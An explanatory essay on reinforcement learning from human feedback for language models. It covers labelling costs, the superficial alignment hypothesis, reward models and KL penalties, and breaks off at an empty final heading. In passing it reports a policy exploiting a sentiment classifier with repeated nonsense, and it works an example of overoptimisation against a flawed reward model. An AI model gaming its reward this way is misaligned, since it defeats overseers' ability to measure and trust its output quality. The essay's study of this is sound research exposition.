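# Reinforcement learning from human judgement on pretrained language models: what it costs and what it makes possible

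## Three kinds of training signal and the argument about their costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it writes. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by sampling from them, one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a huge amount of raw text, which needs almost no labelling. All later training is called post-training, which includes RLHF.

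Two OpenAI papers did much to establish reinforcement learning from human judgement as a way to train language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied it to a pretrained model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The method became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025) attributes ChatGPT's success largely to it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

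Training on raw text appealed to researchers partly because it spared them the work of labelling a new dataset for every task, but RLHF requires paid human work again. Summarising forum posts is a useful example of where that work is needed, because a developer can train a model to do it in three quite different ways. In one post from the Reddit data, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day with a woman he met at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and excited. The model must summarise this in fewer than 48 tokens.

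### Predicting raw text

Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes: words, or pieces of words. GPT-2, the model that Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, introduced, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

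p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the passage starts "we're going to the" and the next token is "beach", a model that gave "beach" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and moves on. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. The models in the Reddit project were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

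In machine learning, "supervision" means that someone has attached the right answer to each example. Nobody does that for pretraining, so Radford and colleagues call it unsupervised. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls it "self-supervised", which is a little more exact because every position has a right answer, the token the writer put there, and the text supplies it for free.

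Pretraining avoids paying a person for each example, but its text still depends on human work. For GPT-2's training set, Radford and colleagues wanted pages that people had found worth reading. Checking a whole web crawl by hand would have cost too much, so they used pages linked on Reddit, keeping only links that other users' votes had given a score of at least three. The resulting set had about 8 million documents, and the paper's acknowledgements thank the many millions of people who wrote the text, shared the links and voted. Developers today also employ people to clean and filter raw text, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say can be labour-intensive in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

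For the beach post, a developer who relies on pretraining doesn't need to collect anything new from people. Many writers on the web end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a short summary, so a good predictor of web text should produce a summary after those letters. Radford and colleagues tested this by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles. GPT-2 wrote what looked like summaries, but it often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

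A base model continues text, and a useful answer is only one possible continuation. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, with a prompt that stops just before the name of the US president in 2006. The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

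### Imitating human-written answers

Supervised learning narrows the model's behavior by training it on examples of the task. The developer collects prompts, each with a human-written answer, and trains the model to predict the answer's tokens given the prompt. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text now consists entirely of the task the developer wants done.

People who post on Reddit often write summaries of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts with summaries and filtered them down to 123,169. Most tasks have no such supply, so someone has to write the answers, and Liu and colleagues list the expense of good answers among the main limits of this kind of training.

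Imitation also trains the model on a slightly wrong objective. Stiennon and colleagues point out that maximising the probability of human text does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as unexpected synonyms. It teaches the model to reproduce the bad examples in the data as well as the good ones. During training the model always continues a person's words, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can disrupt the text that follows.

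The beach post is a small example of the second problem. In his summary, the author describes a first date after three years in a relationship and says he is terrified. He leaves out that this is his first date ever, and "terrified" is stronger than anything in the post. A model that imitated him perfectly would make the same two mistakes.

### Rewarding what people prefer

Reinforcement learning does not need an example answer. The language model, called the "policy" in this role, writes its own summary and receives a score for its quality. Training then makes high-scoring summaries more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. People still have to supply the posts but not the summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use a larger pool of 287,790 posts, many of which had no usable summary attached.

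The reward is a number that can come from any source. For a program, it might come from running tests on the code, and for a sum, from checking the result against a known answer. These automatic rewards are called "verifiable". No such test exists for a summary of a stranger's dating worries, so Stiennon and colleagues paid human evaluators to read a post and two summaries of it and choose the better summary. They collected 64,832 of these choices, which are called comparisons.

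An evaluator looking at the beach post might see the author's summary next to one from the finished policy, which mentions the first ever date, the bicycles and the nerves. The evaluator only has to read the two summaries and choose one. Liu and colleagues give this as a central reason for the method, since comparing two answers is often much easier than composing an ideal one. But a choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, whereas a written summary of forty tokens corrects the model at each token.

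Evaluators could not keep pace with the training, in which the policy wrote a million summaries. A second model, the reward model, therefore does the scoring, after learning from the evaluators' comparisons to predict people's preferences. A "KL penalty" discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

### What cost and capability mean

"Cost" in the argument below means human labour, which is the product of three things:

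cost = judgements in each round × price of a judgement × number of rounds

The rounds matter because a reward model learns from outputs that people have seen. As the policy changes, so do its outputs, and the developer needs judgements of the new ones. In the Reddit project, the earliest reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons. The researchers then trained new policies, sent samples to the evaluators and added the new comparisons to the dataset. Only the last reward models learned from all 64,832.

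*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of commissioning human comparisons at about $1.30 each. At that price, the Reddit comparisons would have cost about $84,000. The real cost may have been quite different, because the $1.30 is based on another project's payments to crowdworkers, while OpenAI paid its evaluators by the hour for thousands of hours.

This definition leaves out computing and the researchers' own time, both of which were considerable. Reinforcement learning on the larger Reddit model took about 320 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one specialised chip running for a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as highly intensive in data and computing, and post-training as moderately intensive in computing and highly intensive in labour. An argument about whether human work comes back therefore has to count that work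 separately from computing.

"Capability" means the range of tasks a model can do and how well it does them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly and usefully adds that capability holds "in specific conditions". GPT-2 could produce a rough summary when someone added "TL;DR" to the end of an article. A model that reliably produces a good summary on request is more capable in this sense, whether post-training taught it something new or only brought out an ability it already had.

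### The argument in steps

The case that human labour returns, and that it is worth having, runs as follows.

1. Predicting raw text gives a model wide ability without labels. Few researchers dispute this, though they differ over how much of the ability is usable before any further training.

2. The same training teaches the model to write text that nobody wants. The web contains abuse, falsehoods and rambling, and a faithful predictor of the web will produce them too. This step is hardly in dispute.

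3. No formula separates good text from bad, so people must judge. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, and a summary that swaps the two people in a quarrel can share nearly all of them. The instructions for the Reddit evaluators listed six qualities of a good summary and offered no fixed rule for trading one against another. Researchers dispute how far this step reaches, because in mathematics and programming automatic checks often do separate good from bad.

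4. Developers must find undesirable outputs and have people judge them, and must do so again as the model changes. An undesirable output is any text the developer does not want the model to produce, from an invented detail in a summary to instructions for a weapon. The dispute is over quantity: how many examples a model needs before it avoids the whole class, and how soon the old judgements go stale.

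5. Such judgements are expensive. People dispute this mostly because they have different comparisons in mind. A sum that would stop a university group may be trivial beside the computing bill of a large company.

6. No cheaper judge does as well. This is the most disputed step. A language model can also compare two summaries, and Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a machine-made comparison, including the text to be compared, at one or two cents.

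The conclusion is that post-training brings back the labour that pretraining removed, but that this labour lets developers train models for tasks they otherwise could not.

The two halves of that conclusion depend on different steps. The claim that the labour returns depends mainly on steps 3, 4 and 6. If step 6 is false, something still has to judge the outputs, but it need not be a person, and the amount of human labour required could fall a long way even if every other step holds. Step 5 determines only whether the returning labour is a large or small problem.

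The claim about what the labour achieves depends on steps 1 and 3. It also depends on the assumption, missing from all six steps, that a model can learn to write better from people who merely recognise better writing. It isn't obvious that this should work, since someone can recognise a good joke without being able to say how to write one, and a one-bit choice conveys none of the reasons behind it. If the assumption were false, developers would pay for the judgements and get little in return.

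The steps can also hold for one task and fail for another. Step 3, for example, is convincing for the beach post but weak for long division. A single model may well have to do both, so its developer may need a great deal of human judgement for some of its training and none for the rest.

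## What a pretrained model already knows

According to step 1 of the argument, predicting raw text gives a model a wide range of abilities without labeled data. Reinforcement learning relies on these abilities because it can only reward text that the model writes, and a model without pretraining almost never writes anything worth rewarding.

### Why reinforcement learning fails from a random start

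Before training, a language model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is about equally likely to write any of the 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible continuations of 20 tokens. Almost all of these are strings of unrelated word fragments. Evaluators comparing two of them as summaries of the beach post would have no reason to prefer either, so a reward model could learn nothing from their choices.

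Pretraining narrows the range enormously. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average loss per token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is about the next token. The untrained model has a perplexity of 50,000. A model with an average loss of 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20. Over 20 tokens, that amounts to a choice among 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, continuations, nearly all of them readable.

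There are still 10²⁶ continuations, but the policy doesn't have to search through them all. If one in a hundred of them is a decent summary, the policy will write one about every hundred attempts. A random policy would need about 10⁶⁸ attempts to produce any of the 10²⁶, and the policy in the Reddit project wrote only a million summaries.

Researchers had this problem with much smaller models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) gives a perplexity of 50 for a good model of its data and about 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for a random one. Its solution was to train the model on next-word prediction first, then apply reinforcement learning to the last few words of each sequence and gradually extend it back to the beginning.

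Perplexity is only an average, though, and a model can have a low one while giving almost no probability to the good answers for a particular task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore propose a different measure:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x in the training data, and π̂(y|x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of responses in the data that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues proved that Cov_N determines whether someone can get a good answer by sampling about N responses and keeping the best. In one of their experiments, coverage got worse during training even as the model's average fit to the data improved. They say reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, though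 the theory there is less complete.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends strongly on the starting model. The researchers rewarded several models only for writing one exact line from a film, and measured how often each model wrote it before and after training.

| Model | Before | After |
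|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B is the largest of the four and learned nothing, because it never wrote the line and so never earned a reward.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model after quite little pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and tried reinforcement learning at many points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs that started this early failed completely. The pretraining text was also unusually rich in mathematics. Reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition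 problems. Pretraining on another 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gains much more than quadrupling the model's size. How useful a pretrained model is as a starting point therefore depends heavily on whether its pretraining text covered the task.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a base model to follow instructions well using just 1,000 examples. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

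On this view, post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has rather than teaching it new ones. Training GPT-2 to summarise on request would be largely elicitation, because it could already write rough summaries. Training a model to translate into a language absent from its pretraining text would be teaching. Elicitation should take less human labour, because people need to supply much less information to select an existing ability than to create one.

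The trouble is that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a given score δ on it:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

They then define a second quantity, C(T_δ | θ), the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model θ. Suppose the task is to answer 90% of a set of grade-school maths problems correctly. A program that did this from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. A program that could call a good pretrained model might need only a prompt and a few lines of code. The hypothesis is then that many complex, useful tasks need only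 a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, each of whose lengths is an upper limit on the complexity. Some put worked examples in the model's prompt. Others contain a compressed set of training examples and train the model on them, and the rest add a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The length includes the Python script and any examples or weights it carries, but not the model or standard software libraries.

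The team tested the base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which have 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows simple rules such as "use only lowercase".

Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of it the script itself, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. With about 151 kilobytes, the size of one picture in a common image dataset, the same model reached 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Instruction following needed larger programs, and the best results came at a little over 1.25 megabytes. Olmo3 7B's pretraining text was nearly 24 terabytes.

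The 64,832 human comparisons in the Reddit project carry at most one bit each, or about 8 kilobytes in total. If so little information can noticeably improve a model's summaries, the model must already have had most of what it needs to write them before this training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also repeated the measurements on untrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. The best program they found for an untrained Olmo3 7B got 1.1% on the maths problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. This strongly supports step 1, since the same adaptation methods achieved almost nothing without pretraining.

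A base model can still need a long program to reach its best performance. SmolLM3's maths score stopped improving only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model, so the program was effectively a new set of weights. Olmo3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes for maths and 3 megabytes for instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to either model. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach. Part of this improvement may have come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers had included in the post-training data.

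A short program can also take a lot of work to produce. The team trained its adapters on up to 395,000 maths examples, but the measured length counts only the finished weights. Task complexity therefore measures how much information a model needs, but is a poor guide to how much work it takes to find that information.

Critics of the hypothesis point out that models keep improving as they are trained on more examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx call it "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They trained several families of models on increasing numbers of examples, and performance rose as a power law, with steady proportional gains and no early plateau. In mathematics and in questions that require combining several facts, a handful of examples changed the style of the answers, but much of the improvement in accuracy came only with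 more examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes a target score, so a task can be easy to do fairly well and very hard to do perfectly. That is reasonable, but it means they give up the strong version of the claim. A developer may need only a few kilobytes of human guidance to get a decent assistant, but far more to gain the last few percentage points.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

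Training on examples can teach a model new things because someone else supplies the answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes every answer itself, so it's less clear how it could learn to do something it couldn't do before. Researchers have studied this mainly in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks provide the reward. They often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, the base model should match the trained one given enough attempts.

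Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the working for 25 of the hardest grade-school problems that a base model had solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

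Testing whether a model can solve a problem in repeated attempts is meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. Yue and colleagues point out that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given astronomically many tries, so without a limit a random policy would count as having every ability.

A pretrained model can sometimes match a version trained by reinforcement learning if its answers start with the right words. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, forced Olmo-3-7B to begin each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. A simple opening was less effective in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made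 a smaller model start with "Alright" on harder problems and recovered only 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They recovered 90.5% by letting the base model write everything except about 4% of positions, where they used choices from the trained model that the base model would not have made by itself.

There is also good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a made-up rewriting language, so they knew everything it had seen. The language's rules replace short strings with single letters, and each problem is to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems the ordinary step-by-step solution doesn't fit, so the model has to find valid shortcuts. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning,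 rewarding only correctly formatted solutions with the right final letter. At the two hardest levels the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved such problems within 16. For instance, it had learned to turn "bae" directly into "a", where the rules first turn "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". The researchers found a similar effect when they trained a general language model to simplify logic circuits.

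More informative rewards can also help. Clay and colleagues trained a model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, while also rewarding correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. One problem is a very small test, and somebody had to work out which steps deserved credit, but the result shows that a low starting success rate doesn't always limit what training can achieve.

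Much of the disagreement comes from testing different tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found true gains at 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Pretraining has often covered standard maths benchmarks too well to meet the first condition. The order of training also matters. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised success at both 1 and 32 attempts, but after training on worked solutions it raised only the single-attempt score. Even in favourable settings, accuracy in *OMEGA* (2025) stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of solution.

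The rest of the disagreement is partly about words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the small steps that make up longer solutions. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will get all ten right about 0.6% of the time. If training raises each step to 95%, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. You could call this a new ability or ten old ones made more reliable, and the practical result would be the same.

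For step 1, the most defensible reading is that pretraining supplies the parts and reinforcement learning can sometimes combine them into something the base model would almost never produce. The experiments used fairly small models and automatic rewards, so they don't show how far this goes at the largest companies or with human judges. But reinforcement learning depends on the model's own attempts with any reward, including a human one.

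A pretrained model may also have seen more than raw text. Wang and colleagues traced the effect of "Okay" partly to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on more carefully selected data. Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data included worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those passages began with "Okay". When the researchers replaced the word with "chicken" throughout the data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. "Okay" had already helped before mid-training, so the effect wasn't entirely due to these passages. Still, developers may have deliberately trained recent base models to have some of the abilities that reinforcement learning elicits. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends using mid-training to supply skills that reinforcement learning will need later.

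### The unpaid work in the training text

People also had to write the ordinary web text. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about $2.14 per thousand words. They then compared the total with an existing estimate of each model's training cost, which covers hardware, energy and in some cases staff.

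Paying people to write the training text would generally cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much as training the model, and about 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel chose their assumptions to keep the estimate low. At their rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. But a developer who had to pay for every word would surely buy fewer of them. Earlier research found that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, so the developer might spend much less than it would cost to replace all the text.

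Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers should pay the writers. Some publishers and social media companies, including Reddit, have made licensing deals, but most writers receive nothing. The main opposing view is that a model learns from text much as a person does, and a programmer who reads a helpful blog post and then gets a raise doesn't owe the blogger a share. Another objection is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train large models.

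Step 1 still holds despite this objection, because it is only the claim that pretraining needs no labels. The broader conclusion, that post-training brings back labour which pretraining removed, needs correcting because pretraining uses an enormous amount of human work. People did that work for their own reasons, and many developers can use the same text without commissioning more, whereas a developer has to pay people to judge a new model's outputs.

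Post-training is the labour-intensive stage only because developers get nearly all of their training text for free. The Reddit project's models were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and none of the text was repeated, paying people to write it at Kandpal and Raffel's rate would have cost roughly $320 million to $480 million. The project's comparisons would have cost about $84,000 at crowdworker prices.

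## How human judgements become a reward

A comparison records which of two summaries an evaluator preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every summary the policy writes. The reward model is trained on the comparisons to produce that number.

### From a comparison to a score

Stiennon and colleagues paired summaries of the same Reddit post, drawing them from the current policy, the model it started from and Reddit users. An evaluator marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary in each pair was better. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the evaluator preferred.

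Evaluators can compare outputs without agreeing on what a particular score means. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their project, but two good evaluators often used the scale differently, and their ratings drifted as the policy's outputs changed.

To recover scores from comparisons, researchers need an assumption about how scores affect people's choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(y) is the reward of output y, then

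P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(y₁) / (e^r(y₁) + e^r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Suppose a model can write only three summaries of the beach post. Summary A is accurate but leaves out that this is the man's first ever date. Summary B includes it. Summary C mocks him for being nervous. If their rewards are 0, 1 and −3, evaluators will choose B over A 73% of the time, A over C 95% of the time and B over C 98% of the time.

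Adding 100 to all three rewards would leave these percentages unchanged. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only reveal differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the Reddit users' own summaries had an average reward of 0.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss on each comparison is

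loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model puts B one point above A and the evaluator chooses B, the loss is 0.31. If the evaluator chooses A, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together. When evaluators choose B 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. Disagreements between evaluators therefore show how large the gap should be.

To test whether the reward model had learned more than surface features, Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which barely changes its ROUGE score. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also had people make small improvements to summaries. The reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of evaluators preferred it 84.1% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When an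 improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that every output has a place on a single scale. Suppose one evaluator ranks three summaries X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, and the best fit gives all three summaries the same reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists among the method's basic assumptions that a suitable reward function exists and that a model can learn it.

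### Training the policy against the reward model

During policy training, another model, the value function, estimates each summary's expected score. Training makes a summary's tokens more probable if it scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy.

The program has to work by trial and error because text comes in whole tokens. It can calculate how a slight change to one of the model's internal numbers affects a probability, but a word can't be changed slightly, so the program can't calculate effects on the score the same way.

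The program also subtracts a penalty from each score:

reward used in training = r(y) − b × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, p₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, and b sets the size of the penalty. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. In the Reddit project, it was a model that had learned to imitate users' summaries, and b was 0.05. If the policy makes each token of a 40-token summary 1.2 times as likely as the reference model does, the whole summary becomes about 1,470 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 1,470 is about 7.3, so the penalty is about 0.36.

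The average of log(p(y) / p₀(y)) over the policy's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. The policy's overall objective is therefore to maximise

expected reward − b × KL(p ‖ p₀)

In an experiment without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels and rewarded it using an automatic classifier that detects positive sentiment. The policy wrote the same nonsense after every passage, including the words "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. A bonus for varied outputs made the text more varied, but it was still nonsense.

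The penalty also reduces how much evaluators have to judge. When Ziegler and colleagues used human evaluators for the same kind of task, they asked the evaluators to choose the happiest or most vividly descriptive continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model had already learned what normal prose looks like from unlabelled text, so the evaluators didn't have to teach it again.

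Training would need a penalty even with a perfect reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy trained only to maximise reward should always write the single highest-scoring output. For the beach post, that means writing B every time. A reader may need only the best summary, but Korbak and colleagues argue that a full range of outputs also lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

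### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/b) over all possible outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers often shorten this to "p*(y) is proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/b)".

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with standard calculus. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, so r(y) − b × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) must have the same value for every output. Solving for p(y) gives the formula.

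Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and b = 1.

| Summary | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1.060 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.01 | −3 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

Z is the total of the fourth column, about 1.66, and dividing each entry by it gives the new probabilities. B becomes the most likely summary and C becomes about 33 times rarer. This policy has an expected reward of 0.64 and a penalty of 0.13, leaving 0.51. Leaving the policy unchanged would give 0.36. Always writing B would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.94, for a total of 0.06.

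C's probability never reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the best policy under a KL penalty does too. At a probability of 0.0003, about 300 in a million summaries would still mock the man. Removing C completely would require a reward of minus infinity. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer can instead choose a target that rules out some outputs entirely, such as one that gives zero probability to any text containing a curse word and keeps all other text in its original proportions. This works for a list of banned words, but no such list exists for mockery.

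The example also shows how much damage one mistake by the reward model can do. Suppose it gives C a reward of +3 instead of −3, perhaps because C was too rare for evaluators to have seen it. Training then raises C's probability from 0.01 to about 0.11. The reward model's average score rises from 0.42 to 0.89, so training appears to be going well. But with C's true reward of −3, the policy's average reward falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Training has made the policy worse, which is a small case of overoptimisation.

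A larger b limits both the damage from the mistaken reward and the improvement from correct ones. With b = 10, the mistaken reward raises the probability of C only to 0.013, but correct rewards raise the probability of B only from 0.39 to 0.42. With b = 0.1, the best policy writes B more than 99.9% of the time if the rewards are correct, and C almost every time with the mistaken reward.

### Reading the solution as Bayesian updating

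Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise probabilities given evidence. The reference model's probabilities are the prior, e^(r(y)/b) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the best policy is the posterior. Before training, B is 0.65 times as likely as A. The evidence multiplies this ratio by e, about 2.72, so after training B is about 1.77 times as likely as A.

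On this reading, b controls how strongly the reward shifts the policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a very weak one as equivalent to treating the evidence as almost absolute truth.

The connection is exact. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

expected reward − b × KL(p ‖ p₀) = b × log Z − b × KL(p ‖ p*)

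The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means making the policy as close as possible to p*. Korbak and colleagues value this equivalence because it separates two ways of failing. The target p* may be wrong, as it is when C has a reward of +3, or training may not reach it.

Nobody can calculate p* for real text by listing every possible output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the policy instead approaches p* by repeatedly sampling outputs and updating. Ziegler and colleagues could check how close it got in their sentiment experiment, where they knew the true reward. They estimated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/b). After training on 2 million continuations, their own policy still had a considerably lower reward, though longer training closed most of the gap.

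When b is small, the formula may be a particularly poor description of the policy that training produces. At the Reddit project's value of 0.05, a reward gap of 1 would multiply the relative probability of two summaries by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A policy that has written only a million summaries is unlikely to have moved that far. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. The penalties can raise the reward model's score at a given distance, but not the true quality.

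Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without a penalty produces nonsense, and methods outside reinforcement learning pull a model towards a target distribution about as well. This is a convincing account of why the penalty matters, but they concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as b and doesn't explain why, in one large experiment, reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The target depends on the same human judgements whether or not the method is called reinforcement learning.

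### How much judging the reward model saves

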